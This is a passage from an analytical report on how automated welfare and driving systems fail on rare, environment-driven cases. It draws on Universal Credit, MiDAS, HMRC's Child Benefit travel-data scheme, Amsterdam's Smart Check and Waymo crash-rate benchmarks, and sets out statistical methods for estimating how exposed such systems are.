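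A department witness also described the assumption behind the design, which was that pay could not move between periods as long as employers reported the contractual payday instead of the actual one. Employers were supposed to do this under tax guidance, but the women's wages still appeared on the earlier dates. The judges found no document showing that anyone had told the minister about the problem. The designers believed the problem would not arise, but the calendar and ordinary payroll practice produced it several times a year for the same people. Universal Credit therefore fits the definition of an environment-generated tail better than Robodebt does.

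Estimates of how many people were affected differ. The court cited "possibly 85,000 claimants" but said neither side had reached a definite figure. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) puts the share at less than 1 percent of people who work and receive the benefit. The department expected about 6.5 million households to be eligible after the full rollout, about half of them in work. If the court's figure refers to that stage, it is about 2.6 percent of working households.

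The memorandum accompanied a rule change that took effect on November 16, 2020, less than five months after the ruling. Officials can now move a monthly wage to another assessment period so that each period contains only one. According to the memorandum, the change would have no significant impact on the public sector. That is hard to reconcile with the costs the department had described in court, although such impact statements may not count software work.

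The Down's Syndrome Association's *Changes from 16 November* points out that the new rule doesn't cover people paid weekly, fortnightly or every four weeks. Someone paid every four weeks is paid 13 times in most years, so at least one of the 12 assessment periods must include two paydays.

The change also didn't automatically compensate people for earlier losses. In the UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2020), the government replied to a member's question about compensation that the remedy would apply "in future." Some claimants could still win corrections on appeal. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a judge set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and ordered the department to remake them.

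### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Employers report wages to the state every quarter, while people claiming unemployment benefits report their earnings every week. MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks and compare the result with each weekly report.

Suppose a man earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks. He truthfully reports no earnings for those weeks. Spreading his wages evenly over all 13 weeks gives $600 a week, so he appears to have hidden $4,200 while claiming benefits.

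MiDAS could treat this as fraud, which requires intent, whereas Robodebt would have treated it as a debt. MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer in time, it could issue a fraud finding without any employee looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest.

In 2017, the agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings made from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them with no human involvement, and 85 percent of those were wrong. Staff had some involvement in the other 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. Another widely quoted figure, 93 percent, comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings.

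These are shares of the people accused, not of everyone who claimed. Some people the agency cleared of fraud may still have received too much money through an honest mistake. Spreading income was only one cause of the errors. Others included unanswered questionnaires and disagreements between workers and employers about why a job ended. The 85 percent figure therefore describes the whole automated process and doesn't show how often spreading income alone led to a wrong finding.

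### Whether a learned model would have done better

A model that learns from past cases needs a label for each one, meaning the answer the model should give. Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 old Robodebt cases, using the department's decisions as labels. Suppose also that averaging produced a debt in 8,000 of those cases, but payslips would have confirmed a debt in only 3,000. A model that copied averaging perfectly would score 100 percent on a test set with the same kind of labels, yet it would wrongly flag at least 5,000 of the people in the original cases.

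Unanswered letters would make the labels even worse. If an agency records a debt or fraud whenever somebody fails to reply, a model trained on those records can learn to flag people who are unlikely to reply, such as those who have recently moved, before anyone has sent them a letter.

Better labels existed in the manual reviews before Robodebt, for which officers had often obtained actual payment details. But the officers had chosen the files that looked most suspicious, so a model trained only on those would probably overestimate debts among the hundreds of thousands of other discrepancies. A random sample of discrepancies, checked against payslips, would have been better training data. Even without a model, that sample would have shown how often averaging was wrong.

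Even perfect labels can't supply information that the records lack. Suppose a second woman had the same yearly wage and claim dates as the woman in the Robodebt example, but worked from January to June and hid her earnings. If employers report only yearly totals, the two women's records are identical, and no model can determine which of them owes money. A model could estimate how many people with such records owe money, and an agency could use that estimate to decide which files an officer should check first, but not to justify billing any particular person. For instance, a model might have learned that students with large discrepancies seldom owe anything, which would have spared many of them a letter.

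Anyone with a calendar and a list of paydays could have predicted the double wages behind Universal Credit's payday problem years in advance. A model that looked for unusual months might also have found them, but the problem didn't require machine learning.

### Whether simple rules are correct for most people

Agencies have good reasons to like simple rules, which are cheap to apply, give the same answer for the same facts, and let agencies pay people quickly. If an agency publishes its method, claimants and courts can also check the result. The Court of Appeal agreed that basing the award on the money a person actually received is sensible in most of the situations Universal Credit covers. If a rule is correct for nearly everyone, paying officers to examine every case could take money away from benefits.

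But the rule has to be correct for most of the people it applies to, who may be very different from the general population.

| System | What the rule expected | Who didn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The same income every fortnight | At least 90 percent of recipients with earnings |
| Universal Credit | One monthly wage per assessment period | Under 1 percent of working claimants, according to the department |
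| MiDAS, when it spread income | The same income every week of a quarter | Unknown |

Robodebt fails this test. An irregular income doesn't always produce a false debt, because small differences from the average may not affect the benefit and some people had under-reported their earnings. But according to The Conversation, more than 80 percent of recipients with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight. In the simplified benefit above, adding A$200 of averaged income to a fortnight with no earnings would create a false debt of A$50.

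Universal Credit's rule passes because it worked for the great majority, but its errors were concentrated. If 1 percent of working claimants had the wrong number of wages counted in seven of 12 assessment periods, as in the 2018 calendar, about 0.6 percent of all assessments would be affected. Spread evenly, those errors would give each claimant one bad month every 14 years, which most people could probably cope with, but the affected claimants had seven in a single year.

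Robodebt's rule was also harder to fix with an exception than Universal Credit's. Universal Credit could keep its general rule and add a narrow exception for monthly wages that arrive early. Under Robodebt, an exception for irregular incomes would have covered at least nine in ten recipients with earnings. Checking their actual fortnightly pay would have required officers and employer records, which the department had introduced averaging to avoid using.

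## Why a successful pilot can fail to predict the rollout

Robodebt's pilots showed in 2015 that most recipients would not respond, but the government launched the scheme anyway. A pilot can also give good results that no longer apply once an agency changes how it runs the system.

A pilot's error rate depends on the software, the checks around it, the staff who do those checks, and the sample of cases. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 people in a pilot, and an experienced clerk catches 80 of the mistakes before any letters go out, leaving 20 errors. If the agency then launches the system without the clerk, the same software will cause 100 errors in the same number of cases. The agency could predict this from the pilot only if the report includes the 80 mistakes the clerk caught.

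### Child Benefit and airline records

About 6.9 million UK families receive Child Benefit, which generally requires them to live in the country. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays the benefit and relies on families to report a move abroad. After a claim for a newborn, it may not hear from the family again until the child turns 16. HMRC used travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to try to find families who had left. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, investigated this effort in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

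For a pilot in 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger records and identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the passenger records had gaps. They showed who intended to fly, so a person who cancelled at the last minute could appear to have left. They also omitted ferries and trains, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry had no recorded return.

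HMRC therefore ran checks before contacting anyone, mainly by searching payroll tax records for signs that claimants still had jobs in the UK. It then opened inquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments immediately and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It found 61 percent of them ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other Child Benefit investigations. It estimated that the full scheme would save £14 for every pound spent.

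The pilot succeeded at finding ineligible claims, but 1,411 of the 3,656 suspended claimants, or 39 percent, turned out to be eligible. The employment check had spared another 527 from suspension, only about a quarter of the people the travel data had wrongly flagged. It missed the rest partly because payroll records don't cover the self-employed.

The scheme used data matching, not machine learning. The OECD incident database entry *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) calls it an AI system, but HMRC told the auditors that staff, not an algorithm, decided each suspension. The case is still relevant to AI because an agency could give a machine-learning model the same travel records, apply the same checks and pilot it in the same way.

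### What changed before the rollout

At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff decided to move the employment check to the end of the process. HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance officers, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. At the workshop, HMRC also introduced a longer form, with 73 questions instead of the pilot's 14, for people who had traveled to most European countries.

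Another change was that the Home Office searched the previous five years of travel for the rollout, after searching only the previous 12 months for the pilot. HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. The longer search included old trips that families could no longer document, and even absences from before a child was born. The Irish Times reports that Mark Toal, a nurse in Belfast, received a letter in October 2025 about a flight in August 2022, and that HMRC wanted to see his boarding passes.

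The government board that oversees such data sharing approved the full scheme in the summer of 2025, based on the pilot. By then HMRC had decided to move the employment check. It didn't tell the board, and the rules didn't require it to report changes made after a pilot. The board therefore relied on evidence about a process that HMRC no longer planned to use.

HMRC began slowly, opening about 2,000 inquiries in the first seven weeks. This slow start could have served as a second pilot, but claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC had closed only about 250 cases when it began opening inquiries faster in mid-September. By the end of October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It then stopped opening inquiries, wrote a simpler version of the employment check and trained the new staff to use it. By mid-November, HMRC had used this check to restore 5,327 payments. Temporary staff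 could do this simpler check, and HMRC could have had it ready before the launch.

### The same comparison for both stages

The pilot's 61 percent leaves out the people the employment check removed, so it can't be compared directly with the rollout. The National Audit Office instead counted every match that HMRC investigated, using results up to April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
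| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Eligible or removed by the check | 1,938 (46%) | 14,156 (59%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC wrongly suspended payments in 34 of every 100 matches in the pilot and 59 of every 100 in the rollout. Without the early check, the pilot figure would have been 46, because the people the check removed would also have lost their payments. Moving the check therefore accounts for about half of the increase, and HMRC could have calculated that half in advance from its pilot records.

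HMRC attributes the rest, the gap between 46 and 59 percent, mainly to letting people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents, a change it made after the problems emerged. It also says the simpler employment check was less strict. The auditors agree that the telephone option probably made passing easier, so some people HMRC cleared may not have been eligible.

The pilot could instead have counted too many families as ineligible. HMRC ended payments to anyone who did not reply, which may have included families still living in the UK. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, claimants overturned about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal. Both percentages depend on how much proof HMRC demanded and on who had left the country.

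The five-year search is another possible cause. HMRC could test this by sorting the rollout cases by date of travel. If the telephone option explains the whole gap, claimants flagged for old trips should have been eligible about as often as those flagged for recent ones. HMRC has not published this breakdown.

Early results from the rollout were also misleading. According to monthly totals in a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026), only 8 percent of the cases closed by the end of November were ineligible, but by July the figure was 39 percent. Eligible families were eager to get their money back and HMRC cleared many of them quickly, but it closed most ineligible cases in January and February. A pilot that ended its count after three months could have made the travel data look far worse than it was.

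### A local failure in a national average

Northern Ireland has an open land border with the Republic of Ireland, and many of its residents use Dublin Airport because it has more flights and lower fares. The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) describes two ways in which this misled the matching:

- A mother flew from Belfast to Italy and came home through Dublin. The Home Office had a record of her departure, but nobody checks passports on the road from Dublin to Belfast, so it had no record of her return.
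- Toal's family went on holiday to England through Dublin. Their flight home, from England to Dublin, looked like a departure from the UK.

The Detail, a Northern Irish news site, investigated the scheme with the Guardian. Its article *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that the travel data used in the pilot flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left. The auditors don't give a local figure for the pilot, so this count rests on The Detail's reporting. It is credible because HMRC's own final figures for the rollout, reported by Marks, show that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland, or 90 percent, were eligible.

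If The Detail's figures are right, 78 percent of the families (101 of 129) were wrongly flagged. But they made up only about 3 percent of the pilot's matches. Leaving them out would lower the UK-wide share of eligible claimants from 46 to 45 percent, so anyone looking only at the UK-wide figure would have missed the problem.

The National Audit Office describes the rollout's problems as a mixture of HMRC's changes and "new issues that had not been detected in the pilot." It also notes that gaps in the data on travel through Ireland were already documented. Both can be true if the pilot's records contained the problem but HMRC didn't examine them by region. HMRC did count poorly by region, first reporting 346 affected claimants in Northern Ireland and later correcting this to about 800.

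HMRC had also considered the risk and dismissed it. Its data protection assessment rated the chance of wrongly flagging families as "remote" and "tolerable," according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. A separate equality assessment predicted that the scheme would affect less than 1 percent of eligible recipients and place a small administrative burden on them. The percentage was correct, since HMRC wrongly suspended payments to about 14,400 families, or 0.2 percent of all recipients. But those families made up about 60 percent of all the families whose payments HMRC suspended, and in Northern Ireland the share was 90 percent.

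The Northern Irish cases closely fit the definition of an environment-generated tail. In its written assessment, HMRC treated wrong flags as rare, but the border and the airport are lasting features that produce them mostly for people in one region. The same family may also take the same route every summer and be wrongly flagged again. By contrast, HMRC flagged one woman because she missed a flight while in intensive care. That was ordinary bad luck, though HMRC should still have expected some missed flights among millions of passengers.

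### Savings and the second rollout

HMRC used the pilot to forecast gross savings of £366 million over five years, including £128 million in the first year. It estimates that the first rollout saved only £60 million, mostly because HMRC completed fewer inquiries than planned. Marks now expects the five-year total to be lower than forecast. The scheme still found more than 9,000 ineligible claims, so the travel data was useful for deciding whom to question, though it was a much weaker reason to stop payments before claimants replied.

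The second rollout began in March 2026 with 50 new inquiries a week. HMRC made these changes:

- Claimants have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments.
- The employment check comes first again.
- The matching includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records.
- HMRC excludes Northern Irish claimants whose recorded trip was to Ireland, and children born after the absence.
- The forms are shorter, and people can send evidence online.

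Giving people time to reply protects them even from errors nobody predicted, while the other changes depend on HMRC having identified the right problems. For example, a self-employed parent who flies from Belfast to Italy and returns through Dublin could still be flagged, because the recorded trip was not to Ireland and payroll records wouldn't show the parent's work.

By late July, HMRC had closed only about 650 of the roughly 4,100 new inquiries and found almost half of those closed cases ineligible. Marks presents this as progress from 39 percent in the first rollout, but the new process removes people with jobs before opening an inquiry. If the 5,327 people removed by the employment check are also excluded from the first rollout, about half of its decided cases were ineligible too. The new figure therefore shows the benefit of checking employment first, but doesn't yet show that the other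 changes have improved the selection.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check after a pilot exposed the system's problems. Smart Check was a machine-learning model that screened welfare applications and selected those that seemed to need an investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, explains that employees reviewed each selected application and made the final decision. It also says that before the pilot, the city expected the model to choose better than a caseworker and treat most groups more equally.

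The city had prepared carefully. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out nationality, gender and age. They also consulted a council that included welfare recipients, which wanted the project stopped. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzes the results of each stage, using totals the city calculated for the reporters.

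Developers first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it selected, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers reweighted the training data, for example by giving more weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose applications had been in order. This nearly removed the difference in the test. In 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications for about three months.

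| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in the test | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Corrected model, in the test | Neither | Men |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

These comparisons use the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. Another measure can reverse the result. The original model wrongly flagged 14 percent of all Dutch applicants and 18 percent of all non-Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, 40 percent of the Dutch and 33 percent of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

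The live pilot also led to more investigations, although the model was supposed to reduce them. These investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem than the caseworkers' had been. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the score needed to trigger an investigation, 0.56, was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers normally selected only about 7 percent of people.

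A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose exactly half of the training cases deserved an investigation and a score of 0.56 correctly meant a 56 percent chance. If only 7 percent of real applications deserve one and nothing else differs, the chance for an application with the same score is

odds = (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096

chance = 0.096 ÷ 1.096 ≈ 9 percent

A higher threshold would have led to fewer needless investigations, but it might not have corrected the new bias, which nobody has fully explained. The applicants may have differed from those in the test, or the bias may have been partly due to chance. The model had also replaced the caseworkers for every application, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same pool of applicants. Leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have allowed that comparison.

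Smart Check is better described as distribution shift than as an environment-generated tail. Correct applications were far more common in use than in the training data, though the designers had not treated them as rare. The city broke down the live results by group, saw that the model had failed the criteria set for it, and shelved it that November. The pilot still put some applicants through needless investigations, which the earlier test had avoided.

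### What a pilot report should state

A useful pilot report lists every safeguard in force, who operated it and how many errors it caught. For Child Benefit, it would have been enough to state that experienced officers checked payroll records and removed 527 of 4,183 matches before payments stopped. A manager who proposed dropping the check would then have known roughly how many more families would lose their payments. The report should also state what the agency counted as an error, how much proof it required and how many cases were still open.

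A pilot should report results by place and by group, with the number of cases behind each percentage. Northern Ireland had only 129 matches, but 101 of them were errors, far more than the 60 or so expected from the national rate. HMRC could have noticed this without knowing about Dublin Airport. It could then have telephoned some of the families or asked Advice NI, a local advice service it funds. Advice NI says it would have warned HMRC about the risk if consulted.

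Finally, the report should name the changes that would make its results out of date. These include a different period or source of data, less experienced staff, a missing or later check, and a harsher consequence for the people flagged. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it can't staff a scheme as planned. The data-sharing board now asks agencies to declare such changes once a year, but agencies should declare them before they take effect. A yearly declaration can come too late, since HMRC suspended payments to nearly 24,000 claimants in three months.

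Some changes can be tested without a new live pilot. HMRC could have used stored records to estimate the effect of moving the employment check. A longer search period brings in people the pilot never covered, so testing it requires new cases. HMRC is again considering a longer period, but one that excludes absences from before the family's claim began. Before deciding, it could try this on a random sample of claimants without suspending anyone's payments, and compare the results by region and by how long ago the trip took place.

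## Estimating how often the environment will produce a case

Nobody has a list of the dark traffic signals that a fleet will encounter next year, so a risk assessor has to estimate the number from other evidence. HMRC, by contrast, can test a change on a random sample of claimants because it has a list of them all.

### Records of the environment

The system's own logs are the easiest evidence to get, but they cover only where and when the system has operated. They can also leave out the conditions the assessor is asking about. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) mention in *Dynamic Benchmarks* that Waymo's cars don't drive in fog, rain or blowing sand above certain limits, so their logs will contain little heavy fog even if the city is often foggy.

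The organizations that run the environment usually keep records too, often going back much further:

| Record | What it can supply | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A power company's outage log | Where and when the power failed, and for how long | Which signals have backup batteries |
| A road inventory | The type, length and traffic volume of each road | Small local roads, and differences between hours of the day |
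| School timetables and bus routes | The corners and hours at which buses stop | Late buses and field trips |
| Payroll records | How often and on which dates people get paid | Self-employed people |

To turn such a record into exposure, the assessor combines it with the system's planned use:

encounters per year = Σ (crossings per hour at a signal × hours per year that the signal is dark)

Suppose a fleet crosses a quiet signal 5 times an hour and a busy one 50 times an hour. The quiet signal is dark for 10 hours a year and the busy one for 1 hour, so the fleet crosses each of them dark 50 times a year, or 100 times in total. An assessor who applied the average of 5.5 dark hours to all 55 crossings an hour would forecast about 300. If the busy signal were the unreliable one, using the average would make the forecast too low. The formula also assumes that traffic is the same at all hours.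 If power cuts mostly happen on stormy evenings, when more people want a taxi, the assessor needs hourly figures.

Public data often record events but not how much the system was used. The US government's file of automated-vehicle crashes doesn't include mileage, so *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) takes mileage from the operator's disclosures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates can therefore cover only operators that publish their mileage. It compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. That method can show what share of a fleet's crashes happen at intersections, but not how often the fleet crashes there.

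### Matching human crash rates to a fleet's driving

Waymo uses the same kind of weighted sum to compare its cars with human drivers. A city's average crash rate is a poor standard for a taxi fleet that spends its evenings downtown. Chen and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, therefore calculated what the human crash rate would be if people drove in the same places as the fleet. They call the result a dynamic benchmark:

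dynamic benchmark = Σ (fleet miles in a cell × human crash rate in that cell) ÷ total fleet miles

The cells are map squares of about half a square mile. The human crash rates came from 2022 police reports and a federal road inventory. The fleet's mileage is the 21.9 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2024. The table gives the factor by which the adjustment multiplied the human rate.

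| Type of crash | San Francisco | Phoenix area | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to police | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any reported injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. A fleet with seven such crashes per million miles would therefore look worse than human drivers before the adjustment and better after it. The figures for deaths are much less certain because there were few fatal crashes. San Francisco's adjustment factor for deaths is 1.10, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.34.

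The factor also changed as the service grew. It was below 1 during Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco, most of which were in the Sunset neighborhood, where human drivers crash less often than in the rest of the city. It rose above 1 as the service expanded into the northeast. An exposure estimate based on the first neighborhood would have been out of date within months.

Time of day also matters. Using traffic estimates for San Francisco from 2016, Chen and colleagues found that Waymo drove 40.5 percent of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1 percent for human drivers. Adjusting for the hour alone raised the human rate of police-reported crashes by 7 percent and of crashes in which an airbag deployed by 16 percent.

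Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, later used commercial traffic data to adjust human crash rates for place, hour and day together. The rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., at 2.67 to 6.23 times the overall average on weekends. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that people drive only 1.5 percent of their miles in those hours. Even at six times the average rate, those hours would account for 9 percent of crashes, so a yearly total is a poor guide to their risk. The full adjustment raised the human rates by 41 to 71 percent. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the adjusted rate would predict.

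Waymo's employees designed the adjustment, and it usually makes the company look better, but the reasoning is sound. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that also favored the company, finding 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

The benchmark has two gaps when the question is about dark signals. It counts crashes, so it misses a car that blocks an intersection for ten minutes without crashing. It also averages over all driving in a cell, so a fleet could beat it by a wide margin and still stop at every dark signal. The method is still useful because an assessor can replace the crash rate in each cell with the number of hours its signals are dark. This won't work for every condition. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for severe weather because nobody had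 measured how much people drive in it.

### Exposure by person and place

An assessor who estimates exposure separately for every junction will get erratic results, since most junctions have short records with few events. Using the city average for all of them hides the bad ones. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that each junction has its own rate and that these rates vary around a common average. One simple version, which combines Poisson counts with a gamma distribution of rates, gives

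estimated rate = (a + events) ÷ (b + years of records)

The average rate over all junctions is a ÷ b. A larger b gives that average more weight in the estimate for each junction. Statisticians estimate b from how much the junctions differ. If they are nearly alike, b is large and a junction's own record has little effect on its estimated rate. Suppose the average is 0.5 power cuts a year, with a = 1 and b = 2.

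| A junction's record | Its own rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| No power cuts in 2 years | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 power cuts in 2 years | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 15 power cuts in 10 years | 1.5 | 1.33 |

Under the model, a junction that has gone two years without losing power could still lose it, and ten bad years count for more than two.

Through June 2026, Waymo reported 0.81 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.56 in Phoenix. Atlanta's rate is less certain because it comes from only 8.6 million miles and about seven crashes, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 1.67. Phoenix's rate comes from 92 million miles and about 52 crashes. A hierarchical model would therefore pull Atlanta's rate toward the overall rate of 0.67 much more strongly than it would pull Phoenix's.

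Insurers call this weighting "credibility." *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies it to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. It measures how similar places are by comparing 5,239 map cells in seven cities, using road maps, census data and records of fatal crashes. Similarity on those measures is a reasonable basis for using one place's crash rate to estimate another's, but cities with similar streets can have very different power grids.

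The report to a decision-maker should then give the rates for the most exposed groups beside the average. For the phone line, "1 call in 1,000" would appear next to "1 call in 10 for the 10,000 people beside the track." Model estimates are better than raw counts for choosing these groups, because some places at the top of a raw ranking have just had bad luck. But the model can also make an exceptional place look ordinary. If the junction with three power cuts in two years has a failing transformer, the assessor should remove it from the common pool and estimate its rate separately.

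### Worst-case subgroups

The mix of cases can also vary in ways the assessor hasn't measured. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a way to find the mix that would hurt a model most, using only the test data it already has. The user chooses three things:

- features that must keep their current distribution, such as patients' ages (Z)
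- features that may change, such as whether a doctor ordered a certain test (W)
- the share of cases to keep (1 − α)

The method then looks for the subset of that size on which the model does worst:

worst-case loss = max E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] ÷ (1 − α), subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1 − α

Here μ is the model's average loss on cases with given features, and h is the share of those cases that the subset includes. The condition on the right keeps the distribution of the fixed features unchanged. Without it, the method might pick a subset of mostly 90-year-olds, which would show little about how a change in testing affects the model.

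Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients, and doctors ordered a blood test for 100 of them, equally often at every age. The model is wrong for 30 percent of the tested patients and 5 percent of the others, which is 75 patients, or 7.5 percent overall. The worst 40 percent of the data contains all 100 tested patients and 300 of the others, and the error rate there is 11.25 percent. In the worst 20 percent, half the patients were tested, and the error rate is 17.5 percent.

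Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a sepsis model trained at a hospital where doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11 percent of emergency patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, doctors ordered it for 23 percent. The worst 39 percent of the first hospital's data also had a 23 percent ordering rate, and the model's accuracy on it roughly matched its accuracy at the second hospital. The method therefore predicted the loss of accuracy without any data from the new site. The model did worst where doctors tested patients widely instead of selectively. The loss of accuracy was small, but only 2.1 percent of the patients had sepsis, so a model could miss many cases and still have high accuracy.

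The method can change the proportions of situations in a dataset but cannot add new ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department records, which don't contain events from an intensive care unit. Very small subsets also give unreliable results unless the dataset is large. The method doesn't estimate how likely the worst mix is. In the sepsis example, a hospital would have to look up its own ordering rate to know which point on the curve applied to it.

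### Cases that arrive together

The usual Poisson model treats each case as a separate event. A compound Poisson process instead counts triggers, such as power cuts, and lets each one produce a batch of cases. If triggers arrive at a rate of λ per year and each produces N cases, the yearly count has

mean = λE[N]

variance = λE[N²]

The square appears because the cases in a batch arrive together or not at all. The variance, λE[N²], is the sum of λVar(N), which comes from differences in batch size, and λE[N]², which comes from the uncertain number of triggers.

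A city that produces 12 separate cases every year has the same long-run rate as a city where a single trigger occurs once every ten years, on average, and causes 120 cases.

| | Separate cases | One large trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers per year (λ) | 12 | 0.1 |
| Cases per trigger (N) | 1 | 120 |
| Average cases per year | 12 | 12 |
| Variance | 12 | 1,440 |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 38 |
| Chance of a year with no cases | 0.0006% | 90% |

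A one-year pilot in the second city would probably produce no cases, and the chance of going even five years without one is 61 percent. An assessor should therefore report the chance of at least one trigger during the system's planned life, along with the size of the batch. Over ten years in the second city, that chance is 63 percent.

Doubling the fleet affects the two cities differently. The first city then produces 24 separate cases a year, so the mean and the variance both double. In the second city, the grid fails as often as before, but each failure now produces 240 cases, so the mean doubles and the variance quadruples to 5,760. A company that expands a successful service can therefore make its worst day much worse even if its failure rate per mile stays the same.

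A large count also proves less when its cases are clustered. Waymo's cars encountered 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, which is good evidence of how they handle dark signals in that kind of blackout but only one observation of how often San Francisco's grid fails.

The model assumes that triggers are independent and arrive at a constant rate, but storms are seasonal, aftershocks follow earthquakes and grids fail more often as they age. It also estimates cases per year, but a remote-assistance team needs to know how many will arrive per minute.

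### What a clean record can prove

Testers often have no failures to count. They can then rearrange the ISO 21448 formula for test effort to get the highest rate that n independent trials without an event still allow, at the 95 percent confidence level:

highest rate = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the statistical rule of three, the true rate of an event could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 trials without one.

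Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars were no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Measuring a fatality rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by then, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before launch.

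Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the smaller of these distances, 275 million miles. But that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo still considers fatal crashes too rare for a direct comparison with human drivers.

Millions of miles are much weaker evidence about power cuts, because the miles are not independent trials of the grid. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles in one city over four years, about as far as Waymo has driven in Austin, and the city has no major power cut. The relevant trials are the four years, so by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 major power cuts a year, or one every 16 months. Running ten times as many cars over the same four years would not lower that limit. To show that major power cuts happen no more than once in ten years, the company would need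 30 years without one.

The power company may already have 30 years of records. Data from other cities can also help if their grids fail independently and at similar rates. Five cities with four years each without a failure provide 20 city-years, which lowers the limit to 0.15 a year.

Even good records leave a wide range of possible rates. Kalra and Paddock's target of 20 percent precision requires about 96 events, whatever their type. If a city has one major power cut every ten years, recording 96 would take 960 years. An assessor who finds three in 30 years can say the rate is probably between one in 48 years and one in 3.4 years. The report should give that range, because a single figure of "one in ten years" would greatly overstate what is known.

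### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory can extrapolate from mild events to estimate the frequency of more severe ones that have not happened yet. Engineers have long used it for floods. In traffic research, the mild events are near misses. Researchers often measure their severity by time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course, with zero meaning a crash.

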